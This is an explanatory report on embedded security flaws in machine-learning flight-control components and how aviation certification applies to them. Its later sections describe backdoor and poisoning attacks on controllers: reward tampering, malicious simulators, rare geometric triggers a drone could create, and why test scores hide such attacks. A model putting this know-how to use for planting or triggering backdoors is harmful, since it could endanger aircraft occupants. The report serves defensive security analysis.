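# Security flaws in the machine-learning components of flight control: how they get in, how they are found, and how aviation standards apply

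## Learned components in flight control and how aviation approves software

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Aircraft makers and their suppliers are building some onboard functions this way, such as spotting other aircraft in a camera image or choosing which way to turn to avoid a collision. The component is nearly always a neural network, which is essentially a long arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers. An engineer can inspect every number and still have little idea what the formula will produce in a particular situation.

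This opacity is a security problem as well as a safety problem. Someone who tampers with the training data, the numbers or the software tools may be able to leave a weakness in the component that no reviewer will find by reading it. Developers can also accidentally leave a weakness that an attacker could later discover. For decades, aviation has approved software by a method that depends on people being able to read it.

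### How a neural network turns inputs into an output

A network takes in a list of numbers (sensor readings, say, or the brightness of each pixel in an image) and produces another list. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, define the type that matters most here, the ReLU feedforward network. The numbers pass through a series of layers, and each layer consists of simple units called nodes. A node multiplies every number arriving from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called a bias. If the total is positive the node passes it on, and if not, it passes on zero. In symbols, where $h_{l-1}$ is the list of values leaving one layer, the next layer computes

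$$h_l = \max(0,\; W_l\,h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

with $W_l$ holding the layer's weights and $b_l$ its biases. The cut-off at zero is the "rectified linear unit" that gives ReLU its name. Without it, any number of layers would collapse into a single straight-line formula, and the network could not represent anything curved or abrupt. The final layer usually omits the cut-off, so that its outputs can be negative.

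Training sets a network's weights. In supervised learning, which aviation projects mostly use, developers gather examples that pair an input with the correct output. A program runs the inputs through the network, measures the error in the outputs, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the developers stop training and freeze the weights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the result "learned" AI, as opposed to "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and its first approvals will cover only learned AI, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

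A frozen network of this kind always gives the same output for the same input. But a set of examples defines the right behaviour only for the inputs it contains. Clavière and colleagues call such a specification "pointwise" and "non-comprehensive". For inputs between the examples, the network's weights alone determine the output.

### Where a network could sit in an aircraft

Perception is the most natural place for learned components, because nobody knows how to write rules that reliably pick a glider out of a cloudy sky. The Swiss company Daedalean has built a product called PilotEye to do this. According to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, a camera on the aircraft scans ahead, and networks search the video for birds, gliders, parachutes and other traffic that may carry no transponder. Researchers have also tried using networks to find runways in images and to spot debris on them. A task related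 to perception is estimating quantities that no sensor measures directly. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network on data from Airbus's in-service helicopters to estimate weight during take-off. A recurrent network carries information forward from one moment to the next.

Later in the chain, a network can help choose what the aircraft should do. It can be used for collision avoidance or for guidance, which means choosing a path or altitude to follow. Collins Aerospace, a large avionics supplier, has a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot.

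At the far end of the chain is the inner loop, the fast control loop that moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder many times a second to hold the aircraft's attitude. "Flight control" strictly means this loop, but the term can also include everything upstream that can change where the aircraft goes. A component's position in the chain largely determines how much harm a bad output can do. A pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation, but a bad inner-loop command reaches the control surfaces before anyone has time to react. None of the civil projects described below puts a network in the inner loop.

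### ACAS Xu, the best-studied example

Much of the research on proving properties of neural networks used in flight relies on a single system, ACAS Xu, which is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. A committee of RTCA, the US body that publishes avionics standards, developed it. ACAS Xu is part of the ACAS X family, which is meant to succeed the present collision-avoidance system, TCAS II. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that TCAS II often gives false alerts. The ACAS X version for crewed aircraft issues advisories to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu adds advisories to turn.

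Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. Six numbers describe an encounter between them:

- the distance from ownship to intruder ($\rho$)
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading ($\theta$)
- the intruder's own heading, again relative to the ownship's ($\psi$)
- the speed of the ownship ($v_{\text{own}}$)
- the speed of the intruder ($v_{\text{int}}$)
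- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation ($t_{\text{sep}}$)

A seventh input is the system's previous advisory. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. In Clavière and colleagues' model, the controller runs once a second, a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

The original design used no machine learning. Its engineers described the encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of successive choices whose results depend partly on chance. A computer used this model to calculate a score for every advisory in every situation, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. The scores are stored in a lookup table, and its size is a problem. The raw version needs hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned out the horizontal table by a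 factor of about 180, it took up more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer that Christensen and colleagues cite has 512 MB of memory.

Researchers therefore trained a set of neural networks to imitate the table in about 3 MB, roughly one seven-hundredth of the space. They divided $t_{\text{sep}}$ into 9 intervals and trained a separate network for each combination of interval and previous advisory. With 5 possible advisories, that makes 45 networks. At each step the controller picks the network that matches the last advisory and the current $t_{\text{sep}}$, feeds it the other five numbers, gets back a score for each advisory, and issues the one with the best score. If that is "weak left", the controller uses a different network a second later. Each network is tiny by modern standards. An even share of the 3 MB is about 67 kB, which holds fewer than 17,000 weights and biases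 at four bytes each.

The network imitates the table closely but not exactly. On simplified versions of the problem, the best designs that Christensen and colleagues tried matched at least 97% of the table. In the remaining few per cent of situations, the network used alone would give a different advisory from the one in the table.

These networks are a research prototype. The ACAS Xu that RTCA standardised takes its advisories from tables. The open-source versions that many researchers now use, HCAS (horizontal) and VCAS (vertical), are even further from a real product. For example, HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues put the full-specification systems at up to ten thousand times the size of these proof-of-concept tables. A flaw found in the networks, or a proof about them, may therefore not apply to equipment on an aircraft.

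The prototype is still popular because the table gives the intended answer at every point on its grid, so researchers can check a network against it exhaustively. No such table exists for all the images a camera might take, so conclusions from ACAS Xu may be too optimistic for perception systems.

### Failure conditions and assurance levels

Aviation regulators start by asking what would happen if a function failed. For large aeroplanes in Europe, the governing rule is CS 25.1309, which covers any equipment or system on board. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) traces how this rule is put into practice. Engineers following the recommended practice ARP4754A list the ways each function can fail, grade the severity of each failure condition, and use that severity to assign a development assurance level (DAL). The design of the system around the function can also affect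 the level. The table follows the FAA scheme in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), with level E added for completeness.

| Failure condition | How likely it may be | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | A |
| Severe major (also "hazardous") | Improbable | B |
| Major | Improbable | C |
| Minor | Probable | D |
| No safety effect | No limit | E |

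A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, or about one in a billion hours. An aircraft flying day and night would take some 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours, so no manufacturer can demonstrate the figure by test flying. For hardware, engineers can reach it by combining the measured failure rates of parts and adding redundancy. Software has no failure rate in that sense, because it doesn't wear out and a bug produces the same wrong result every time its conditions occur. Regulators therefore require a rigorous development process for software instead of a failure probability. The DAL sets how rigorous the process must be, based on the severity of failure.

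The target is also meant for accidental failures. When an attacker can deliberately create the conditions for a failure, the odds of those conditions arising by chance are a poor measure of the danger.

The level depends on the function, not the technology, so two networks of similar design can face very different demands. The Collins altitude adviser is at level D because the pilot is always free to disregard it. The target for PilotEye is level C. An incorrect ACAS X advisory could send an aircraft towards the intruder, with possibly catastrophic results, which suggests a level near the top of the scale. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator, EASA, will not at first accept learned components at level A or B. That excludes them from most inner-loop control on an airliner, where a failure can cause the loss of the aircraft.

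### The idea behind DO-178C

Once software has been assigned a level, developers use DO-178C, the document the FAA, EASA and Transport Canada rely on to approve software on commercial aircraft. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) explains that DO-178C, published jointly by RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, specifies the development process and the checks for each level.

Its central idea is traceability. Suppose a requirement states that a warning must sound whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Developers break this into more detailed requirements, write the code that implements them, and record which lines serve which requirement. Then they test that, with the gear up, the warning sounds at 490 feet but not at 510. They also test what happens when things go wrong. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial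 aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the conditions engineers have to cover.

The links between requirements, code and tests run in both directions. Every requirement must lead to code and to a test, and every line of code must lead back to a requirement. The second direction matters more for security. Developers also measure which parts of the code their tests have exercised, and they must explain any part that never ran. The explanation may be that the code should not be there. The standard was designed to catch honest mistakes, and a skilled saboteur might well get round the check. Even so, an extra instruction to ignore the landing gear on certain dates would not trace back to any requirement, and a reviewer could see that.

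With a neural network, this chain breaks at the code because no single weight implements a requirement. Reviewers also can't distinguish a weight that serves a hidden purpose from any other by looking at it.

### What regulators had approved, and what had flown, by late 2026

As of October 2025, no civil aviation regulator had certified any safety-critical AI, according to an account of PilotEye published that month by AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots. PilotEye was then the leading candidate for certification, and the FAA and EASA were examining it in parallel. It had passed two of the four audits that regulators use to follow a software project, and the third had been due to begin that summer.

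PilotEye's expected certification date kept moving back. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, put it in early 2025. By June of that year, the aviation news outlet AIN (2025) put it at the end of 2025. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, then said that an AI-based traffic detection system, presumably PilotEye, could be certified early in 2026, according to a summary in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

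PilotEye was probably still uncertified in early December 2026, as no announcement of a certificate had come to light. It could have been approved without publicity, but that would be odd for a product whose maker had billed it as probably the world's first of its kind. However, when the defence company Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean in January, it described Daedalean's technologies as "certified" in the closing blurb of its press release. This is weak evidence of an approval, because the blurb named no certificate, product or authority, and the release also refers to continuing to develop AI for civil aviation.

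A second candidate, EASA's July 2026 approval of Embraer's runway-overrun alerting system for its E-Jet E2 airliners, can't be counted as the first approval of a learned component. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected EASA's first AI approvals to come in runway-overrun alerting, with traffic detection next. But Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) does not mention machine learning. It describes algorithms that weigh speed, mass, flap setting, braking capability and runway condition, all of which conventional code can do.

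The most concrete civil step is a formal issue paper in which the FAA and Collins agree on what evidence would show that the altitude adviser's network complies with the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, take this as a demonstration that regulators can certify such software under existing processes. The agreement is a precedent, but a modest one, because it comes before approval and covers a level D function.

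European rules are also unfinished. EASA handles individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements it writes for technology the ordinary rules don't cover. It issued one for learned components, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, in April 2022, and published its first general proposal on AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Ryan also describes a cockpit system for helping crews make decisions, which was presented as a demonstration at EASA's conference that month.

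Experimental work has gone further than certification. Daedalean and the FAA flight-tested a landing-guidance system built on neural networks, in a joint research project that produced an FAA report in 2022. The Airbus Helicopters weight estimator has run on legacy avionics computers despite their limited memory. Valot and colleagues judge it suitable for deployment on aircraft in functions such as on-board alerting, but they report a demonstration, not a system in service.

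Military aircraft come under separate airworthiness authorities, so a military flight is not evidence of civil approval. AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Dassault had flown two AI cockpit algorithms on its Rafale fighter, with a version planned for the 2030s in mind. Daedalean's new owner also plans military uses for the company's technology, including navigation without satellite signals and autonomous decision-making for high-speed aircraft. Those uses would place learned components much closer to the controls than a traffic alert does.

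## What counts as an embedded security flaw

An embedded flaw is a weakness, planted or accidental, that is already in a component when the supplier delivers it and that someone can exploit to cause harm. This definition adapts the one in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. The external fault could be an attacker's false signal or a burst of radiation. Either fault can be malicious or innocent. The internal fault can also lie dormant for years until a particular input activates it.

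In symbols, let $B$ be the set of inputs for which the installed network's output would lead to harm if the aircraft acted on it. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that an attacker can bring about. The component carries an embedded flaw if the two sets overlap:

$$A \cap B \neq \emptyset$$

Because $A$ depends on the surroundings, the same weights can be flawed in one aircraft and harmless in another. An altitude adviser that goes wrong only at 60,000 feet is no danger in an aircraft that can't climb that high. *Building Trust* (2024) defines AI vulnerabilities at the level of the whole system for much the same reason. However, $A$ can extend beyond the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work, because attackers have no reason to stay within that range.

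### Four problems that look similar

A random hardware failure happens after delivery. For example, radiation might flip a bit in the aircraft computer's memory and change a weight in flight. A second computer with its own copy of the weights would probably still give the right answer. But if the delivered weights are wrong, every copy in the fleet is wrong in the same way, so a second computer doesn't help.

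An honest design error can be an embedded security flaw. Avizienis and colleagues note that the weakness behind a typical software exploit, such as an unchecked buffer, is a developer's mistake. Other innocent faults come from deliberate trade-offs, such as replacing the ACAS Xu table with smaller but inexact networks. An honest error is purely a safety problem only if nobody can create the conditions that expose it.

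An adversarial example is not itself an embedded flaw, because it is an input rather than a property of the component. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misbehave in use. This can happen even if no one has altered the model since its developers finished it. The error still exposes a weakness in the model, which is an embedded flaw if an attacker could produce a harmful input of that kind in flight. A backdoor's trigger is also an input, but it works because someone altered the model beforehand.

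The last of the four is an ordinary bug in the software that runs the model. Engineers can check for this by running the installed weights on a second, independently written program. If the error disappears, the fault was in the software, and DO-178C already covers that because people can read the code. *Building Trust* likewise leaves the platform and supporting libraries out of its definition. A model file can also contain hidden malicious code that runs when the software loads the file. A draft European standard of May 2026, CEN/CLC's *Artificial intelligence*, calls this a model deserialization attack. Although the code arrives with the model, it is conventional code, so conventional security methods apply.

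### The attacker's access, knowledge and aim

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker might have. The table sets them against the points of access that matter for an aircraft.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Nearest NIST capability |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Add or alter training examples, with or without control of their labels | Training data control, label limit |
| Training | Alter the training program, including its source of random numbers | Source code control |
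| Weights | Change the finished numbers | Model control |
| Tools | Alter third-party libraries used to build the model | Source code control |
| Hardware | Read or corrupt weights on the aircraft computer | None |
| Inputs in flight | Falsify a sensor reading, or manoeuvre another aircraft | Testing data control |

The sixth capability, query access, means submitting inputs to the model and seeing its outputs. For avionics, an attacker would usually need to get hold of a unit to do this. The taxonomy has no separate entry for hardware because it leaves attacks on the platform to traditional cybersecurity, although it mentions hardware techniques for stealing a model.

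Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and may have only query access, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and try the same attack on the real one. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers make it to test a system against the worst possible adversary.

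The taxonomy sorts attackers' aims into integrity, availability and privacy. In flight, an integrity attack would make the system give a wrong advisory of the attacker's choosing. An availability attack might cause so many false alerts that crews switch the system off. Poisoning that degrades a model this broadly usually lowers its measured accuracy, so acceptance testing would be more likely to catch it than a flaw confined to a few inputs. A privacy attack could extract the model's weights, which doesn't harm the aircraft directly but makes a white-box attack possible.

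### Where the NIST categories blur

The 2025 edition treats predictive AI separately from generative AI, and the networks in this field are predictive. It classifies attacks on predictive AI by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's aim, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning happens during training, and evasion once the model is in use.

A backdoor usually involves both stages, because someone plants the behaviour during training and someone must later supply the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues say that no other attack in the literature needs control of both training and testing data, though they also say that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the source code. To use the usual kind against an aircraft, an attacker would need access to the supply chain and a way to influence a later flight. A naturally occurring trigger, such as a particular place, would remove the second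 requirement.

Model poisoning, or tampering with the model itself, appears under three headings in the index: availability, integrity and supply chain. The first two are aims and the third is a means of attack, so a single attack can belong under two headings. The glossary's entry for "trojan" is also ambiguous. It defines the word as a malicious change to a model but accepts it as a synonym for "backdoor pattern", the change to the input that triggers the backdoor.

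The taxonomy excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, which is its most important gap for aviation. It covers the same flaw once someone exploits it, usually as evasion. A safety team and a security team could therefore each assume the other is dealing with it.

### ReLUSyn and the unmodified network

Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2020), in *ReLUSyn*, attacked networks that nobody had tampered with. Their attacker can read the weights but can change only the sensor readings, and wants the smallest change that produces a different advisory. The researchers turned this into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method suits ReLU networks because a variable that is either 0 or 1 can record whether each node's cut-off applies, which leaves only straight-line formulas. In outline, the program solves

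$$\min \|\Delta x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t(x+\Delta x) < s_j(x+\Delta x)\ \text{for all } j \neq t, \qquad |\Delta x_i| \le c$$

Here $x$ is the true input, $\Delta x$ is the false part, and $s_j$ is the network's score for advisory $j$. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, and $t$ is the one the attacker wants. The limit $c$ keeps the changes small enough to escape notice. For ACAS Xu, $c$ was 5, but the paper does not give the units.

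| Inputs changed | Searches | Attacks found | Mean time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 100 s |
| 2 | 40 | 9 | 549 s |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 1,452 s |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 5,030 s |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 7,229 s |

The successes add up to 33 out of 140, though the paper's text gives 32. Searches for harder goals mostly failed. Two of 16 succeeded when the attacker also specified the second-best advisory, and none succeeded when the attacker specified the order of all five advisories. HCAS, the simplified horizontal system, was easier to attack, and 20 of 28 searches for the basic goal succeeded.

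The low ACAS Xu figures don't prove that the remaining cases are safe. Attacks succeeded less often when the attacker could change five inputs instead of four, even though an attacker with five can always leave one unchanged. Unfinished searches may explain this, since Kashyap and colleagues report that the solver often ran out of time on complex networks. The long searches also make it hard to compute an attack during an encounter, but an attacker could prepare one in advance.

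The study is weaker evidence of danger in flight because it tests single advisories and reports no flight simulation. It therefore does not show that any of these changes would cause a collision. Kashyap and colleagues also concede that the weights of a safety-critical system are hard to obtain.

A successful attack does not necessarily reveal a flaw in the network. The original lookup table also changes its advisory when the inputs cross a boundary, so if a false reading puts the intruder on the wrong side, even a perfect controller will turn the wrong way. The weakness then lies in the sensors, or in the system's reliance on them. To show that the network was at fault, the researchers would have needed to feed the same false readings to the table and find that its advisory did not change. They report no such comparison.

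### Three hard cases

Suppose the network has an accidental error at one encounter geometry, and an outsider can create that geometry by steering a drone. Most of the ACAS Xu inputs depend partly on what the intruder does, so the outsider needs no access to the aircraft's electronics. This is an embedded flaw if the resulting advisories lead to harm, and formal verification has found encounters with the prototype networks that end in collision. It fits NIST's definition of an adversarial example poorly, because every sensor reading is true and nobody has modified the input. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) quotes a broader definition that fits better, in which a vulnerability is any set of conditions that allows someone to violate a security policy, and its causes include "unexpected interactions between systems".

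An unintended bias in the data is harder to judge. For example, a traffic detector might tend to miss white gliders over snow because its training images included very few of them. This is a safety defect, and it is also an embedded flaw if someone who learned of the gap could exploit it, perhaps by flying a white aircraft over snow. The test doesn't depend on whether anyone left those images out on purpose, which an examiner might never find out. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data unless the examiner makes assumptions about the attack.

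The last case is a model that is safe until engineers compress it for the aircraft computer. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32, and the rounding slightly changes the function the network computes. When two advisories have nearly equal scores, the rounding can change which one the system chooses. An attacker might also exploit it. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that common quantization methods can turn an apparently benign language model into a harmful one, but that work doesn't establish whether the same can be done to a small flight network. In the definition, "component" has to mean the compressed version that flies, because tests of the full-precision model check a different function.

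### Why failure rates do not describe an attacker

A failure rate assumes that nature picks the inputs. If an aircraft meets other traffic $\lambda_n$ times per flight hour, and a natural encounter falls in the harmful set $B$ with probability $p$, the failure rate is $\lambda_n p$. An attacker adds a second term:

$$\text{rate} = \lambda_n p + \lambda_a q$$

where $\lambda_a$ is the number of attacks per flight hour and $q$ is the chance that an attack reaches $B$. The rarity of $B$ in nature does not appear in the second term at all.

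Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is one encounter every ten flight hours, and one natural encounter in a billion is harmful. Harmful natural encounters then occur at a rate of $10^{-10}$ per hour, below the $10^{-9}$ limit for catastrophic failures. Now suppose attackers make one attempt per ten million flight hours and half succeed. The second term is then $5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, fifty times the limit. A million randomly simulated natural encounters would have about a 99.9% chance of missing $B$, but an attacker who has the weights can search for it directly, as ReLUSyn does.

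An attacker is still limited by the speeds a drone can fly and perhaps by the expertise needed to find a harmful input, so $q$ can be small. But engineers can't measure $q$ or $\lambda_a$ the way they measure the wear of a pump, because both could jump overnight if someone published the flaw, and every aircraft with the same weights would be exposed at once. Avizienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that they saw no consensus yet on how to measure dependability and security.

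The definition ignores intent because a defect should be removed whatever its cause. If developers correct a network that turns the wrong way, neither nature nor an attacker can exploit the error. The cause still matters in practice, because developers cannot count on finding every defect and fixing each one cleanly. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) warns that patching a model may mean retraining it at considerable expense, or may not be feasible at all. Retraining can also change the network's behaviour elsewhere, so the developers have to test it again. CEN/CLC's draft accepts that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk.

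Developers have to choose which defects to look for and which to fix first. If they rank defects by how often they occur naturally, a one-in-a-billion error would be near the bottom, but the possibility of attack could move it to the top. What they should do after finding a flaw also depends on whether it was deliberate. They should correct an honest mistake and look for similar ones, but if someone planted the flaw, everything else that person or supplier worked on is also suspect.

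## Backdoors planted during training

An attacker who can influence training can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, occurs. Researchers have planted backdoors in many simulated controllers and in a few small robots. No published study appears to have planted one in a fixed-wing flight controller or in the ACAS Xu networks, so the case for concern about aircraft depends on how far these results carry over.

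### A formal definition

Researchers call a controller's rule for choosing actions its policy. Let $\pi(s)$ be the action that a clean policy chooses in situation $s$, let $T$ be the set of situations that contain the trigger, and let $a^\dagger$ be the attacker's action. An ideal backdoored policy is then

$$\pi^\dagger(s) = \begin{cases} a^\dagger & \text{if } s \in T \\ \pi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

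In a backdoored ACAS Xu network, $T$ might be a narrow band of encounter geometries and $a^\dagger$ might be the advisory "strong left". In every other encounter, the network would give the same advisory as a clean network.

Trained networks only approximate this ideal, and attackers get close to it by training for two goals at once. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, write both goals as one formula. Leaving out the terms for past inputs, it is

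$$\min_{\pi^\dagger} \sum_s \Big( \|\pi^\dagger(s+\delta) - a^\dagger\| + \lambda\, \|\pi^\dagger(s) - \pi(s)\| \Big)$$

where $s+\delta$ is situation $s$ with the trigger added. The first term is small when the triggered controller comes close to the attacker's action. The second is small when the controller matches the clean policy without the trigger, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much that counts.

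An attacker who can alter only the data never computes this formula, but training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples pushes the weights in the same direction. In supervised learning, the poisoned examples pair inputs that contain the trigger with wrong outputs. Many controllers are instead trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. Here the attacker can also tamper with the rewards, so that the action the attacker wants earns a high reward whenever the trigger is present.

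### Why test scores barely move

Testers usually score a controller by its average result over many ordinary runs. In any run that never enters $T$, an ideal backdoored policy does exactly what the clean one does. If a run enters $T$ with probability $p$, and a single run can lose at most $L$, the average score $J$ obeys

$$|J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\pi)| \le p\,L$$

Suppose a clean controller completes 97% of its test runs, and one run in 10,000 happens to meet the trigger condition. Even if a backdoor made the controller fail all of those runs, the completion rate would drop only to about 96.99%.

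Some definitions make the score even less informative. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, require triggered situations to lie outside everything the controller normally encounters, so $p$ is zero in ordinary testing. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) requires the backdoored policy to earn at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the best achievable total, rather than to copy the clean policy. The attacker can choose the most harmful policy within that limit, and it is guaranteed to pass if the pass mark is below that level.

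The backdoor is also easy to learn. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *UNIDOOR* that linking one trigger to one action, unlike the controller's real task, involves no planning or trade-offs. A network with spare capacity can therefore usually learn both.

### From road signs to robots

BadNets, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, made the idea widely known. In its best-known example, a sticker on a stop sign made an image classifier report a speed limit. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) described itself as the first study of backdoors in systems that make a series of decisions. The same year, Kiourti and colleagues released TrojDRL, which planted backdoors by poisoning rewards and which researchers still use as a baseline. *Stop-and-Go* (2020) extended the method to simulated controllers that set a car's speed in traffic. Several of the newest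 attacks listed in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) instead target large models that steer robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions.

### What changes when the network controls a machine

A small colour image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 21,168 numbers, so an attacker has plenty of room for an inconspicuous patch. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so an odd value is easier to notice. According to *Stop-and-Go*, triggers are also harder to design for speeds and distances than for images, partly because speeds and distances vary naturally.

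Whether an attack works can depend on which inputs carry the trigger. In preliminary tests on a simulated running robot, Dai and colleagues put the trigger in three of the robot's sensor values. The attack succeeded 91.5% of the time with one set of three values and never with another.

However, the trigger can be a real situation, with no false data. *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (2023) considers a self-driving car with a backdoor triggered by a combination of its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The attacker drives the car ahead and brakes hard, which triggers the backdoor and makes the following car accelerate into it. The equivalent for ACAS Xu would be an approach geometry that the attacker produces by flying a drone. Such a trigger can be very rare even with five inputs. A region spanning 2% of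 each input's range takes up $0.02^5$ of the input space, about three parts in a billion.

The other big difference from image classifiers is feedback, because a controller's action changes its next input. This can help the attacker, since one bad command may put the machine somewhere it can't recover from, but it can also undo the attack. The ACAS Xu prototype switches networks whenever its advisory changes, so if the attacker had planted the backdoor in only one of them, a clean network would take over a second later and might reverse the turn. To cause a collision, the attacker would probably need a trigger that lasts for many seconds and backdoors in several networks.

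A trigger can also be spread over several inputs, each of which might look ordinary by itself. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a patch in one image, from sequential ones, such as a particular series of actions over four time steps. A controller needs some memory to recognise a sequence, and the only memory in the ACAS Xu prototype is the previous advisory.

### Forcing one action or changing the whole policy

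Ma and colleagues call a backdoor action-level if the trigger forces one particular action, such as a sharp turn at a critical moment. A policy-level backdoor changes the controller's goal. In their example, the trigger makes a self-driving car head for a hospital instead of a school, and the attacker doesn't care which route it takes.

Action-level backdoors are a more plausible threat than policy-level ones to small networks without memory, such as those in ACAS Xu, because they work with any kind of network. By repeating the trigger, an attacker can use an action-level backdoor to steer the machine step by step. Policy-level backdoors usually require a network with memory and an attacker who controls the training.

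A backdoor can force some actions more easily than others. Preliminary attacks by Dai and colleagues succeeded at least 99% of the time on three simulated robots when the target action was at the limit of the robot's range. With a target in the middle of the range, success fell to 11% on one of them. If the same held for an aircraft, a backdoor that pushed a control surface to its limit would be easier to plant than one that commanded a specific moderate deflection. ACAS Xu chooses from five advisories, so an attacker would not need to force a precise value.

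### Poisoned rewards in simulated tasks

Earlier attacks gave the controller a fixed reward for taking the action the attacker wanted, and Ma and colleagues found that no fixed value worked everywhere. A larger reward made the backdoor more reliable but damaged normal performance. Their method, UNIDOOR, adjusts the reward as training proceeds. The attacker must be able to read and change the recorded experience from which the controller learns, and later alter the controller's inputs to supply the trigger.

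Researchers tested UNIDOOR with 53 backdoors on 11 simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a one-legged robot hop. With one backdoor per controller, the attacks succeeded on average 85.0% of the time, and the controllers kept a normal score of 0.939 on a scale where 1 is the upper reference value. TrojDRL's fixed reward achieved 57.6% and 0.908 in the same tests. The comparison used only the reward rules of the earlier attacks, so it doesn't show how their full methods would have performed. When the researchers planted several backdoors in one controller, UNIDOOR's success rate fell to 67.7%.

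The averages also hide some visible damage, as the hopping robot's normal score was only 0.819. A tester with a clean controller for comparison would probably notice a loss of that size, but a developer whose only copy came from poisoned training would have nothing to compare it with. Reinforcement learning results also vary between training runs, so the developer might attribute a mediocre score to bad luck.

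Rathbun and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need access to the rewards. Their attacker supplies the simulator, while the victim calculates the rewards privately. When the trigger is present, the simulator makes every action except the attacker's chosen one lead to poor results, so the policy learns to take that action. They proved that a policy can be optimal in this simulator only if it takes the attacker's action when triggered and performs well otherwise. The proof assumes that acting at random is never the best strategy, which is true of almost any useful task. It applies only to perfectly trained policies, which real training does not produce.

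### A backdoor in a policy trained to be safe

Safe reinforcement learning tracks a second total alongside reward, called cost, which goes up whenever the controller breaks a safety rule. The controller is trained to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. This limit may not rule out dangerous hidden behaviour.

*PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor in the controllers of simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The space also contained five vases, normally placed at random, and the trigger was a particular arrangement of them. The attacker runs the training, perhaps as a contractor or as the publisher of a ready-made model, and trains the controller to imitate a careful policy in normal conditions and a reckless one when the vases are in the chosen places. This is closer to a policy-level backdoor than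 to a single forced action. Guo and colleagues don't count it as poisoning, since the attacker sets the training goal directly.

In one test with a simulated car, the average penalty for safety violations was 16.7 without the trigger and 46.8 with it, against a limit of 25. The reward also rose, from 16.9 to 26.6, because the car no longer took detours around hazards. Anyone who monitored only the car's success at its task would have concluded that it was doing better. A clean policy trained with the same safety method had a penalty of about 20 in either arrangement of the vases, so the vases themselves did not cause the increase.

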